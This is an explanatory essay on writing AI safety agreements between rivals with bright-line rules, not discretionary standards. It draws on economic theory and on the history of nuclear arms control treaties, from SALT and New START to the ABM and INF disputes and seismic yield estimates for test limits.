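# Minimizing discretionary judgment in AI safety agreements between rivals

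## Rules, standards and why rivals distrust judges

An AI safety agreement is a promise between developers of advanced artificial intelligence, or between the governments that oversee them, to limit what the developers build or how they build it. The parties who most need such a promise are often rivals, such as the United States and China or companies competing for the same customers. Each has reasons to cheat and suspects the other of cheating, so they are likely to dispute any term whose breach is a matter of opinion. Negotiators in arms control, trade and engineering have spent decades learning to write terms that leave less to opinion.

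An AI agreement might contain the term "no training run above 10^24 operations" or the term "no unsafe model". The first would forbid anyone to use more than a trillion trillion arithmetic steps to create a single AI model. To check whether a developer had complied, a suspicious rival would need to know how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. That count may be hard to get, and the developer may falsify it, but once both sides accept the same count, they have nothing left to argue about. With "no unsafe model", they could study the same model and the same test results and still disagree. One side might point to an alarming answer in a laboratory test, and the other might reply that no real user would ever see it.

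The computation limit is a *bright-line rule*, or simply a rule, which is a term whose breach anyone can establish from a stated fact, such as a number, a date or whether an event happened. Lawyers call "no unsafe model" a *standard*, a term that requires someone to weigh circumstances, as "reasonable", "adequate" and "for defensive purposes" do. (Engineers also use "standard" for published specifications that products must meet, so "legal standard" is clearer where the two could be confused.) Every legal standard calls for *discretionary judgment*, a decision that the agreement leaves to someone and on which informed, honest people could differ.

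Computation is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the parties care about, here a model's power to do harm. *Verification* is checking whether the facts match what a party promised or declared. *Adjudication* is a third party's decision on what a term means or whether someone broke it. The computation limit needs a great deal of verification but, if well drafted, little adjudication, while the standard "no unsafe model" needs plenty of both.

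Five questions locate the judgment in any agreement.

| Question | "No training run above 10^24 operations" | "No unsafe model" |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Training runs, once the parties define where one run ends and another begins | Any model, though its danger varies with its users, tools and safeguards |
| What is measured? | Arithmetic operations | Nothing in particular; test results, accidents and expert opinion all bear on it |
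| How much error is tolerated? | A margin the parties can state, such as 5 percent | Safety has no agreed unit, so no margin |
| Who declares a breach? | Either side, from the count | Someone whose opinion the accused must accept |
| What follows from it? | A penalty the parties can fix in advance | A penalty that depends on how bad the judge thinks the breach was |

Even the top row of the computation column leaves some room for judgment. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a hypothetical US-China agreement to declare and monitor every training run above a threshold, and asks how monitors should add up the computation in a run that a developer has spread over several sites. Until the parties settle that, the threshold will be precise but what counts toward it will be unclear.

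### What a rule costs

Legislators face the same choice in traffic law. They can set a rule, such as a limit of 100 kilometres an hour, or a legal standard, such as a ban on driving at an unsafe speed. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing: legislators give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court gives a legal standard its content afterwards. Rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to choose the right number in advance. Legal standards take more work to use, because drivers must guess what a court will consider unsafe and the court must judge each driver's speed separately.

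Let D be the cost of drafting a term, u the cost of applying it once, and n the number of times it applies. The rule is cheaper overall when

n × (u_standard − u_rule) > D_rule − D_standard.

Rules are therefore better than legal standards when the conduct is common, but not when it is rare. Very large training runs are rare, which by this reasoning would count against a rule. Between rivals, though, applying a legal standard can do far more harm than the legal fees. One side has to accuse the other, the accused can sincerely reject the accusation, and a single such dispute may end the agreement.

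Rules also prohibit some safe conduct and permit some dangerous conduct. A speed limit may forbid driving at 110 on an empty, dry motorway, which endangers nobody, yet allow 95 in fog, which may kill someone. Similarly, a weather-forecasting model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations would break the computation limit harmlessly, while a more skilled developer might build something dangerous with 9 × 10^23. Kaplow separates this problem from the choice between rules and legal standards, since the errors come largely from simplicity. Legislators could write an intricate rule with different speed limits for fog, lorries and darkness. AI negotiators could likewise exempt weather models, but they would then have to define a weather model, and a developer with something to hide would have an incentive to make its model fit the definition.

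### Why "none" holds better than "a little"

Kaplow's driver answers to a court, but hostile states mostly don't. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) asks how adversaries reach understandings with no court and sometimes with no conversation. Schelling, an economist, tried coordination games on acquaintances and questionnaire respondents. In one, each player claimed a share of $100 without consulting a partner, and both got nothing if their claims came to more than $100. Thirty-six of forty claimed exactly $50. In another, players commanded opposing armies on a map and had to choose matching boundaries to avoid a battle. Twenty-eight drew the boundary along the river, while the fifteen who ignored the river drew fourteen different lines.

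Schelling concluded that people who cannot negotiate properly need terms that differ in kind from the alternatives, because a difference of degree gives neither side a reason to stop at one point rather than the next. His example was poison gas, which the armies of the Second World War did not use against each other in battle. A rule of "no gas" avoided the questions of how much, where and against whom that "some gas" would have raised, and each side could see at once if the other had broken it. He applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence*, asking, "Nuclears only when the situation is desperate? How desperate is that?" (quoted in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, 2026). An exception for desperate situations would have turned the rule into a legal standard, and the desperate party would have judged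 whether its own situation met it.

No contract enforced the nuclear restraint, yet in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) described six decades without nuclear use in war. Early on, US officials tried to end the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. In 1953 President Eisenhower approved a policy document that treated nuclear weapons as available like any other munitions, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to remove what he called the taboo. The taboo survived, and it covered even warheads smaller than the largest conventional bombs. Its value grew with age. In 1964 President Johnson cited nineteen years of non-use as part of what made any use such a grave decision. Fear of retaliation also contributed to the restraint, so the clarity of the line does not fully explain it, and Schelling left open how much was luck.

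Adversaries sometimes observed such lines literally. During the Korean War, American aircraft left Chinese airbases alone on the unwritten understanding that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea. Chinese pilots flying from Manchuria therefore touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets.

Schelling also described how a determined official could erode a line by breaching it when the breach seems trivial. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small warhead that kills by radiation with comparatively little blast, feared such erosion because a weapon so easy to justify would make the next nuclear weapon easier to justify.

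A cap of 10^24 operations lacks the natural prominence of "no gas". It is one point on a continuum, conspicuous only because it is a round power of ten. Roundness helps somewhat; Schelling observed that a car salesman who names a rock-bottom price of $2,507.63 is practically inviting the customer to knock off the $7.63. A signed text helps far more, because the parties no longer have to guess each other's number, but it does not remove the pressure to move the number later. Schelling defended conspicuous stopping places by asking "if not here, where?", and that defence is weaker at 10^24 than at zero.

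### Rigid terms and open ones

*Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) explains incomplete contracts by the cost of writing them. An incomplete contract may have *discretion*, meaning that it does not describe the parties' behaviour in enough detail, or *rigidity*, meaning that their obligations do not vary enough with circumstances. The rule "no unsafe model" leaves too much discretion, while the computation cap is too rigid because it stays at 10^24 whatever developers learn to do with that much computation.

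Which defect to accept depends on the stakes and on how much the world is likely to change. When a party's choice matters little, or its own interest already leads it to choose well, the drafters can leave it discretion. When a bad choice would do great damage but circumstances change little, a flat obligation works nearly as well as a detailed one and is much easier to write. Setting different obligations for different circumstances is worth the extra work when the stakes are high and conditions shift. AI seems to fit this case. A cap that fell by a fixed percentage each year would be a simple clause of this kind while remaining a rule.

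The world trading system deliberately binds governments on trade policy while leaving them free over most domestic policy. Maggi (NBER Reporter, 2011) argued that the cost of writing contracts helps explain this mix. He added that a court may then have to fill the gaps in the agreement. Governments that wanted those gaps left open may object.

### Inspections give away secrets

Even a perfect rule is useless if nobody can find out whether a party obeyed it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states don't simply let inspectors in, despite how much money arms control would save, because an inspector who can confirm compliance can usually also learn other things, including some that would help in a war.

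Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other offers it a better settlement in return for restraint. The state tempted to arm will keep its promise only if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k.

Here k is the cost of trying to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period, and G is the gain from success compared with being caught and punished. S is the value that peace saves for the two states to share, δ is the weight they give to the next period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches a failed attempt (a successful one becomes known without monitoring). The left side is the expected loss from forfeiting the deal, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

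Monitoring must catch a larger share of failed attempts when a cheat could gain more. With the invented values δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, S = 2, k = 0.1 and G = 5, the deal holds if monitoring catches about 31 percent of failed attempts. If the prize G rises to 8, monitoring must catch about 68 percent.

That sets a minimum level of transparency. There is also a maximum, because the more inspectors see, the better their state would do by attacking or racing ahead, and at some point it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. When the minimum exceeds the maximum, no level of inspection works. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

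Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships. These took years to build in the open, where spies and newspapers could follow the work, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. The same powers failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and only close inspection would have revealed the switch. Britain refused that inspection partly to hide how low its military stocks had run.

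Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s, even after suspending his weapons programmes, because the office that had hidden those programmes also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Recordings of his meetings support this explanation. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

Engineering can sometimes reduce how much a state must reveal to prove compliance, or increase how much it can safely reveal. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without exposing the design of the permitted ones. Daley wants something similar for AI because a data centre is large and visible but may serve commercial products, intelligence work and the armed forces at once. Records that prove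 a training run stayed under a cap could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its chips. He concedes that it is still conjecture whether anyone can separate evidence of compliance from the secrets when a hostile state is trying to recombine them.

A neutral monitor who saw everything and reported only "complied" or "did not comply" would in principle remove the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman add that both sides must trust the monitor, and a state may doubt its impartiality. A judge needs even more trust, because a monitor can be caught misreporting a count, but no one can demonstrate an error when a judge's reading of "unsafe" favors one side. Rivals who lose such a ruling tend to blame the judge, and some have disabled the court, as the United States did by blocking appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body.

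### The case for vague wording

There are still good arguments for vague terms. Lawyers often deliberately use phrases such as "best efforts" and "good faith" in large commercial contracts. In *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law*, Gennaioli and Ponzetto modelled contracts whose parties exploit every loophole before biased judges. In their model, the best contract contains vague clauses even when courts are very imperfect. Each lawsuit over a vague clause also creates a precedent that allows later contracts to be more complete.

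The result applies only partly to rivals, because it assumes a court whose decisions bind the loser and accumulate as precedent. Two governments without such a court have the disputes but no precedents to help settle later ones. Vague wording does make it easier for them to sign, since each government can describe "adequate safeguards" in its own way at home. If the alternative is no agreement at all, a loose promise that keeps officials talking may be worth having. The problem comes at the first serious accusation, when the two governments have to confront their different interpretations.

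The other argument for vagueness is that precise rules go out of date, and quickly in AI. As developers find more efficient methods, a training run that complies with a computation cap can produce a model the cap was meant to prevent. Daley notes that a model can also gain abilities without a new training run, by doing more computation while working on an answer. A standard such as "no unsafe model" would not go out of date in this way. But a cap can carry an expiry date or a schedule of reductions, and these are rules too. If progress is faster than the schedule assumed, someone has to judge that the cap no longer works. The parties would then be arguing about a future limit rather than about whether one of them broke the agreement.

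### How developers build and test a model

Developers make a modern language model in stages. In *pretraining*, a program adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection of documents. *Reinforcement learning* usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

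*Training computation* is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days.

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, including dangerous things such as helping someone build a weapon. Passing shows that the model has the ability, but a model may fail only because the testers did not find the right way to ask.

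## Missile treaties: counting launchers and disputing the purpose of radars

Between 1972 and 2010 the United States signed a series of nuclear missile treaties with the Soviet Union and then with Russia. The negotiators could not measure the danger of nuclear war, so they limited equipment. The terms mostly worked as intended when they covered objects the other side could see and count, but terms that depended on an object's purpose led to years of accusations.

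An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can reach another continent and usually launches from a silo, a concrete shaft in the ground. Submarines fire similar missiles from vertical tubes. Silos and tubes are both called *launchers*. The explosive is the *warhead*. One missile may carry several, each inside a *re-entry vehicle*, a heat-resistant shell that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere.

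### What a satellite can count

In 1972 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would admit the other's inspectors. Each relied on what the treaties call *national technical means*, the satellites, radars and other equipment a state uses to observe another from outside its territory. Satellites can photograph silos, which take months to dig and cannot be moved, but the photographs don't show how many warheads are on the missile inside.

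The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) therefore produced a freeze on launchers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States kept its 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618, and neither side accepted a limit on warheads or bombers. In Article V of *1972 SALT I* (1972), each party agreed to check compliance by national technical means and not to interfere with the other's, which in effect allowed each to watch the other with spy satellites.

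The freeze held, and the competition shifted to warheads, which it did not limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1* recounts that American engineers were already fitting missiles with several warheads that could each strike a separate target. By the mid-1970s the US Air Force had put missiles with three warheads in 550 of its 1,054 silos. Without adding any launchers, the United States had a force that carried 2,154 warheads instead of the 1,054 it would have carried with one per silo.

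SALT I also contained vaguer language. It forbade "significant" increases in silo dimensions, but the negotiators removed most of the judgment from that word by agreeing that it meant more than 10 to 15 percent. The agreement also forbade either side to convert silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the negotiators never agreed on what made a missile "heavy". The American delegation announced its own definition, which the Soviet delegation did not accept. Soviet engineers then put the SS-19, a much bigger missile than the light one it replaced, into converted silos. Critics in Washington called this a breach of the agreement's spirit, but the SS-19 had not exceeded any agreed numerical limit.

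### Giving every missile a number

By 1991 the two governments were ready to limit warheads themselves. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. To avoid opening every missile, the negotiators used a *counting rule*, which assigns an object an agreed number whatever its true contents. A shared database listed the number for each existing missile type, such as three for the American Minuteman III and ten for the Soviet SS-18. Multiplying those numbers by the count of launchers visible to satellites gave the legal total.

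A party might still design a new missile to score low. The U.S. State Department's text of the *START Treaty* contains a small algorithm to prevent this. A new type counted for the largest number of re-entry vehicles that its owner had released in any one flight test. Rehearsals counted too: if the missile went through the motions of dropping a re-entry vehicle without releasing one, that added one to the score. For most new types there was also a minimum, the largest whole number below

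0.4 × T ÷ w.

Here T is the missile's throw-weight, roughly the payload it can send to its target, and w is the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle its owner has tested on it. Suppose a missile has a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and its lightest re-entry vehicle weighs 150 kilograms. The formula gives 5.33, so the missile counts as carrying at least five warheads even if its owner has only tested it with three.

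The negotiators could not agree on whether that minimum should apply to a missile whose front section was of a fundamentally new design, so they left the question to a joint commission. Until the commission agreed on something else, the flight-test number would stand and neither side could introduce more than two such types. Every missile would therefore have a number even if the commission deadlocked.

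Other START clauses used dated events to determine what counted and when, so neither side had to judge the other's intentions. A silo counted once builders had finished digging it and pouring the concrete, or twelve months after they started digging, whichever came earlier. Any long-range cruise missile of a type first tested from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988 counted as nuclear, whatever it carried.

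### One bomber, one warhead

The *New START Treaty*, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, set three limits for each side:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not.

According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping many empty launchers for a sudden expansion.

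For missiles, the parties stopped using assigned numbers and counted actual warheads. Each government declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the other could choose a missile at short notice and inspect it. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles, as long as inspectors could still count them. Inspectors therefore learned how many warheads a missile carried without seeing their design. This kind of engineering eases the trade-off between transparency and security.

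Under New START, each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, though bombers can carry as many as 16 to 20. The first American declaration, in February 2011, totaled 1,800 warheads. *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, from the Federation of American Scientists, works out what made up that total.

| | Counted under the rule | Estimated weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles on land and at sea | 1,656 | 1,656 |
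| Bombers | 144 | up to 300 |
| Total | 1,800 | up to 1,956 |

The rule overcounted nuclear bombers and undercounted their weapons. Only about 60 of the 144 bombers had a nuclear mission, and the others counted because they still carried some of the equipment for one. Those 60 had far more than 60 weapons available to them.

Kristensen (2010), who directs the federation's research on nuclear arsenals, had found a wider gap in the forces of the year before. He estimated that the United States had 2,100 deployed warheads and Russia had 2,600, but that only 1,650 and 1,740 of them would count under the new rule. The 36 bombers at Russia's Engels air base would count as 36 weapons, although the base might hold hundreds. Since the treaty had no separate limits for missiles and bombers, a government could also use the room left by undercounted bombers to put more warheads on missiles. Kristensen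 called the rule "fake" and asked why the negotiators had not chosen ten or twelve weapons per bomber if the number had to be arbitrary.

Both governments had reasons to accept the bomber counting rule. They normally keep bomber weapons in bunkers, so an inspector who looked inside an aircraft would find nothing to count. American negotiators wanted to count the weapons in the bunkers, but Russia refused, so the parties settled on an inaccurate number that both could check. START had already counted each bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead, so the number was familiar. *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2010) adds that bombers alarm planners less than missiles do, because they take hours to arrive and their crews can turn back. The United States had more bombers than Russia, so if either side gained from the rule,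 it was the United States, which had wanted a true count.

Counting launchers still required some judgment. A launcher no longer counted once its owner had converted it so that it could not fire a nuclear missile, but the other side had to be satisfied that the conversion worked. When the limits took effect in 2018, Russia complained that the United States had met them partly by converting 56 submarine tubes and 41 bombers in ways that Russian inspectors could not confirm. The two governments never settled the dispute. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen the tubes, four on each submarine, though the Federation of American Scientists, in *The Aftermath*, expected the work to take months if not years.

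### After the inspections stopped

New START broke down over the war in Ukraine, not over ambiguity in its counting rules. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation and said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States then did the same. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia had reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit.

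After that, the limit was still clear, but Washington had lost its best means of checking compliance. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, quote the State Department's finding for 2024, which ruled out any large-scale excess but said that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year, and that the United States could not determine whether Russia had complied. They estimate that Russia has 1,596 warheads on its missiles, which is above the limit of 1,550 even without counting bombers, yet they also think that Russia appears to have stayed within the limits. Outside estimates are too imprecise to settle a difference of about fifty warheads.

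New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year. President Trump first called this a good idea, then let the treaty expire without formally answering and asked for a new and better one. According to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026), the Russian foreign minister told parliament six days after the expiry that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. Each side therefore still expects the other to watch the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, rather like the unwritten wartime restraints that Schelling described, but no inspectors verify it.

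On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no limits or timetable, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has long refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. Negotiations had still not begun in December, Daryl Kimball wrote in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

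### A radar in the wrong place

Alongside SALT I, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles. Each feared that an enemy that had defended its whole country against missiles might attack first. The treaty allowed a few interceptors at fixed sites and forbade a defence of the national territory. Interceptors are fairly quick to build, while the huge radars that would guide them take years, so the negotiators paid particular attention to radars. But both countries also needed large radars for early warning, and a radar that can detect incoming warheads can also help to shoot them down.

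Article VI required any new early-warning radar to stand on the periphery of the country and face outward. There it could give warning but was badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior, and an attacker could easily destroy it first. Location and direction were proxies for purpose, and satellites could observe both. However, the negotiators also exempted radars for tracking objects in outer space from their general limit on large radars, and this exemption depended on purpose alone.

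In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* described it as ten storeys high and close to Soviet missile bases. It faced northeast, where the border was almost 3,000 miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

If the Krasnoyarsk radar was for early warning, its location broke the treaty. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty allowed space-tracking radars anywhere. *Krasnoyarsk radar*, in The Christian Science Monitor, pointed out that the radar's orientation was ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage and of little use for following satellites. This was strong evidence, but it concerned the designers' intentions, which the Soviet government could go on denying.

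It did so for six years. American officials raised the radar in the treaty's joint commission in 1983, without result. Moscow in turn accused the United States over its early-warning radars in Greenland and England, which Washington defended as permitted upgrades of older stations. In December 1986 a Soviet official conceded in an internal note that the Krasnoyarsk antenna pointed the wrong way and that the radar contradicted Article VI. In public, Soviet diplomats offered compromises. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that they would dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, and Gorbachev later proposed turning it into an international space centre. Washington insisted on its destruction. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, an ambassador complained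 that the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission and the Russians determined not to give one.

In September 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the American secretary of state, James Baker, that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar and that the Soviets had chosen the site for convenience and cost, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2019). He then told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation" of the treaty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

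If Shevardnadze's account was true, the Soviet cover story was false, but so was the worst American suspicion, that the radar would direct a nationwide missile defence. The rule about location had identified a real breach without anyone needing to know the radar's purpose. The exemption for space tracking allowed the argument to last so long.

### Words that technology overtook

Article V of the ABM Treaty, reprinted in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, forbade both sides to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. In 1983 President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included lasers and other weapons in space. In October 1985 his administration announced that the treaty allowed it to develop and test these weapons.

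The "broad" interpretation relied on Article II, which described an ABM system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Lasers were not on that list, so under this interpretation Article V did not ban them. Agreed Statement D, a side text, called for the parties to discuss limits on future systems based on "other physical principles". Administration lawyers argued that the negotiators would not have needed Statement D if Article V already covered such systems.

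Defenders of the "narrow" interpretation answered that "currently" showed the list only described the technology of 1972, and that an ABM system was any system to counter strategic missiles, whatever its parts. They argued that Statement D was still needed because Article V left out fixed land-based systems, so without the statement a government might have put lasers at its permitted site. Several of the treaty's American negotiators and the Soviet government took this side. Senator Sam Nunn studied the records of the 1972 Senate debate and concluded that senators had approved the treaty on the narrow reading.

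The treaty gave nobody authority to decide between the two readings. The Reagan administration kept its tests within the narrow reading while maintaining that the broad one was correct, and Congress refused to pay for tests that went further. The Clinton administration dropped the broad reading in 1993. An AI agreement that defined "training" by the methods in use when the parties signed would be open to the same dispute.

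A separate clause, Article VI, caused trouble in the 1990s. To prevent a disguised missile defence, it forbade the parties to test other weapons "in an ABM mode" or give them the ability to stop strategic missiles. But the United States was by then developing interceptors against short-range missiles such as Iraq's Scuds, and these interceptors differ only in degree from a defence against strategic missiles. The faster an interceptor flies and the faster the targets it can hit, the more useful it becomes against an ICBM.

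In September 1997 the parties tried to replace the phrase with numbers. An interceptor that flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second would comply, provided nobody tested it against a target that flew faster than 5 kilometres per second or had a range of more than 3,500 kilometres. (An ICBM's warheads arrive at about 7 kilometres per second.) The parties set the same limits on test targets for faster interceptors, but could not agree that staying within them was enough to comply, so each government would judge its own faster systems.

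The numbers thus settled the easier cases and left the difficult ones to judgment. The agreements never took effect. President Clinton did not send them to the Senate, where many members opposed the ABM Treaty itself, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### A clear limit and a disputed missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had an unusually clear rule. It banned the United States and the Soviet Union from possessing, producing or flight-testing any ground-launched ballistic or cruise missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Because the ban was total and included missiles with conventional warheads, neither side had to count missiles or determine what they carried. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections continued until 2001.

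In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it. Both sides accepted the rule that made a ground-launched missile with a range of 501 kilometres illegal, but they disputed how far this one could fly.

A cruise missile's range is hard for outsiders to establish. The treaty defined it as the distance the missile could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel, but a crew can always fly it a shorter distance. The parties had also agreed that a developer could test a missile intended for ships or aircraft at any range from a fixed launcher on land. American intelligence officials said in 2018 that Russia had used this exemption as cover. They said Russian crews flew a missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one,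 so each test looked legal on its own.

Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher in January 2019 and gave its range as 480 kilometres. American and other NATO officials stayed away, arguing that inspecting a missile's container does not reveal its range. The United States did not name the missile publicly until 2017 and never released the tracking data behind its charge. Publishing such evidence may reveal how the accuser's sensors work. Governments that trusted American intelligence accepted the charge, but Russia could tell everyone else that Washington had shown them no proof.

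The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues note that debris from Russian strikes on Ukraine confirmed early in 2026 that Russia had used the 9M729 there. Debris identifies the missile, and anyone who also knows the launch point can work out how far it flew. Ukrainian accounts put one flight in 2025 at more than 1,200 kilometres. This is about as strong as evidence gets in such a dispute, but it came more than six years after the treaty had ended. Limits on the size of nuclear tests were also clear, but the measurements were contested, which led to years of argument.

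The five questions locate the judgment in a different place in each treaty.

| Question | New START warhead limit | ABM Treaty radar clause | INF Treaty ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Deployed missiles and bombers | New early-warning radars, but not space-tracking radars | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| What is measured? | Warheads on missiles, plus one per bomber | Location and direction, once the parties agree on the radar's purpose | Range, which for a cruise missile means distance until the fuel runs out |
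| How much error is tolerated? | None; 1,551 is a breach | None for location; purpose has no unit | None; one missile is a breach |
| Who declares a breach? | Each government for itself | Each government for itself | Each government for itself |
| What follows from it? | Talks, or withdrawal | Talks, or withdrawal | Talks, or withdrawal |

### Commissions without a casting vote

Each of these treaties had a joint commission where the parties could raise complaints. The Standing Consultative Commission served SALT I and the ABM Treaty, while START, the INF Treaty and New START each had their own. Delegations from both sides met in private, and a commission could act only when both agreed. There was no neutral chair to break ties and no outside court to hear appeals. Neither superpower would have let a third country outvote it on a matter of national survival, or shown that country the secret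 evidence needed to judge a dispute.

The commissions did useful work when neither side had much to lose. In the 1970s Soviet delegates complained that large shelters the Americans placed over missile silos during construction hid them from satellites. The Americans said the shelters protected the concrete from the weather. After several years of discussion, they made the shelters smaller and then stopped using them. New START later specified that environmental shelters do not violate the ban on concealment. Privacy helped because a government could change its behavior without admitting wrongdoing. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the United States removed that option by demanding a public admission.

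The commissions failed to resolve the most serious charges. The INF Treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 to discuss the 9M729 missile, and each side repeated its position. New START's commission was due to meet in Cairo in November 2022, but Russia called the meeting off.

A party that could not resolve a dispute through a treaty's commission could withdraw. New START allowed withdrawal on three months' notice if a government decided that "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". This is a pure legal standard, and only the party invoking it judged whether it was met. The ABM and INF treaties had similar clauses, which the United States used to withdraw from both.

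The terms that apply while a commission disagrees matter a great deal, because it may never agree. START specified a number to use for every disputed missile. New START only let each party raise a new kind of strategic weapon in the commission, and set no rule for counting the weapon in the meantime. When Russia unveiled a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 2018, it maintained that the treaty did not cover them. They were still outside the limits when the treaty expired, and American officials now want any successor to include them.

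## Nuclear test limits: measuring 150 kilotons and defining zero

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed in July 1974, forbade underground nuclear weapon tests of more than 150 kilotons. A kiloton is roughly the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the limit was about ten times the *yield*, or explosive energy, of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments accepted the limit, but for most of the 1980s Washington charged that Moscow was probably exceeding it, while many American seismologists thought the evidence pointed to compliance. Washington and these seismologists disagreed about how to calculate a test's yield from the size of the tremor it caused.

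The 150-kiloton limit had little to do with what anyone could measure. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount that the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer before the Soviets had answered, because the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150.

### From a tremor to a yield

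Each country tested on its own territory while the other listened from abroad. An underground explosion squeezes the surrounding rock and sends out *P waves*, which travel through the earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists measure the waves at many stations and average the results into a *magnitude*, on a scale where one whole unit means waves ten times as large. Explosions of known yield then provide the conversion:

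m = a + b × log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants fitted to past tests. The US government classified its own constants, but *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives values for each country's main test site.

| Test site | a | b | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 5.68 |
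| Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan | 4.45 | 0.75 | 6.08 |

An explosion of a given yield produces a larger seismic magnitude at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, than in Nevada, because the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs P waves while the old, cold rock under Semipalatinsk transmits them well. A Soviet test that complied with the 150-kiloton limit could register a magnitude of 6.08 there. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would estimate a yield of about 470 kilotons, three times the limit.

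The remedy is to subtract a *bias correction* from the Soviet magnitude before converting it to a yield. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, small errors in the correction have large effects on the estimated yield. If b is 0.75, an error of d magnitude units multiplies the estimate by 10^(d ÷ 0.75), so leaving out a bias of 0.35 multiplies it by about 2.9. American scientists had an early warning of this in 1965, when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

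### "Likely" violations

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration protested in private. In 1977 the centre's scientific advisers agreed that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, the advisers recommended one about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to be sure they did not underestimate Soviet tests.

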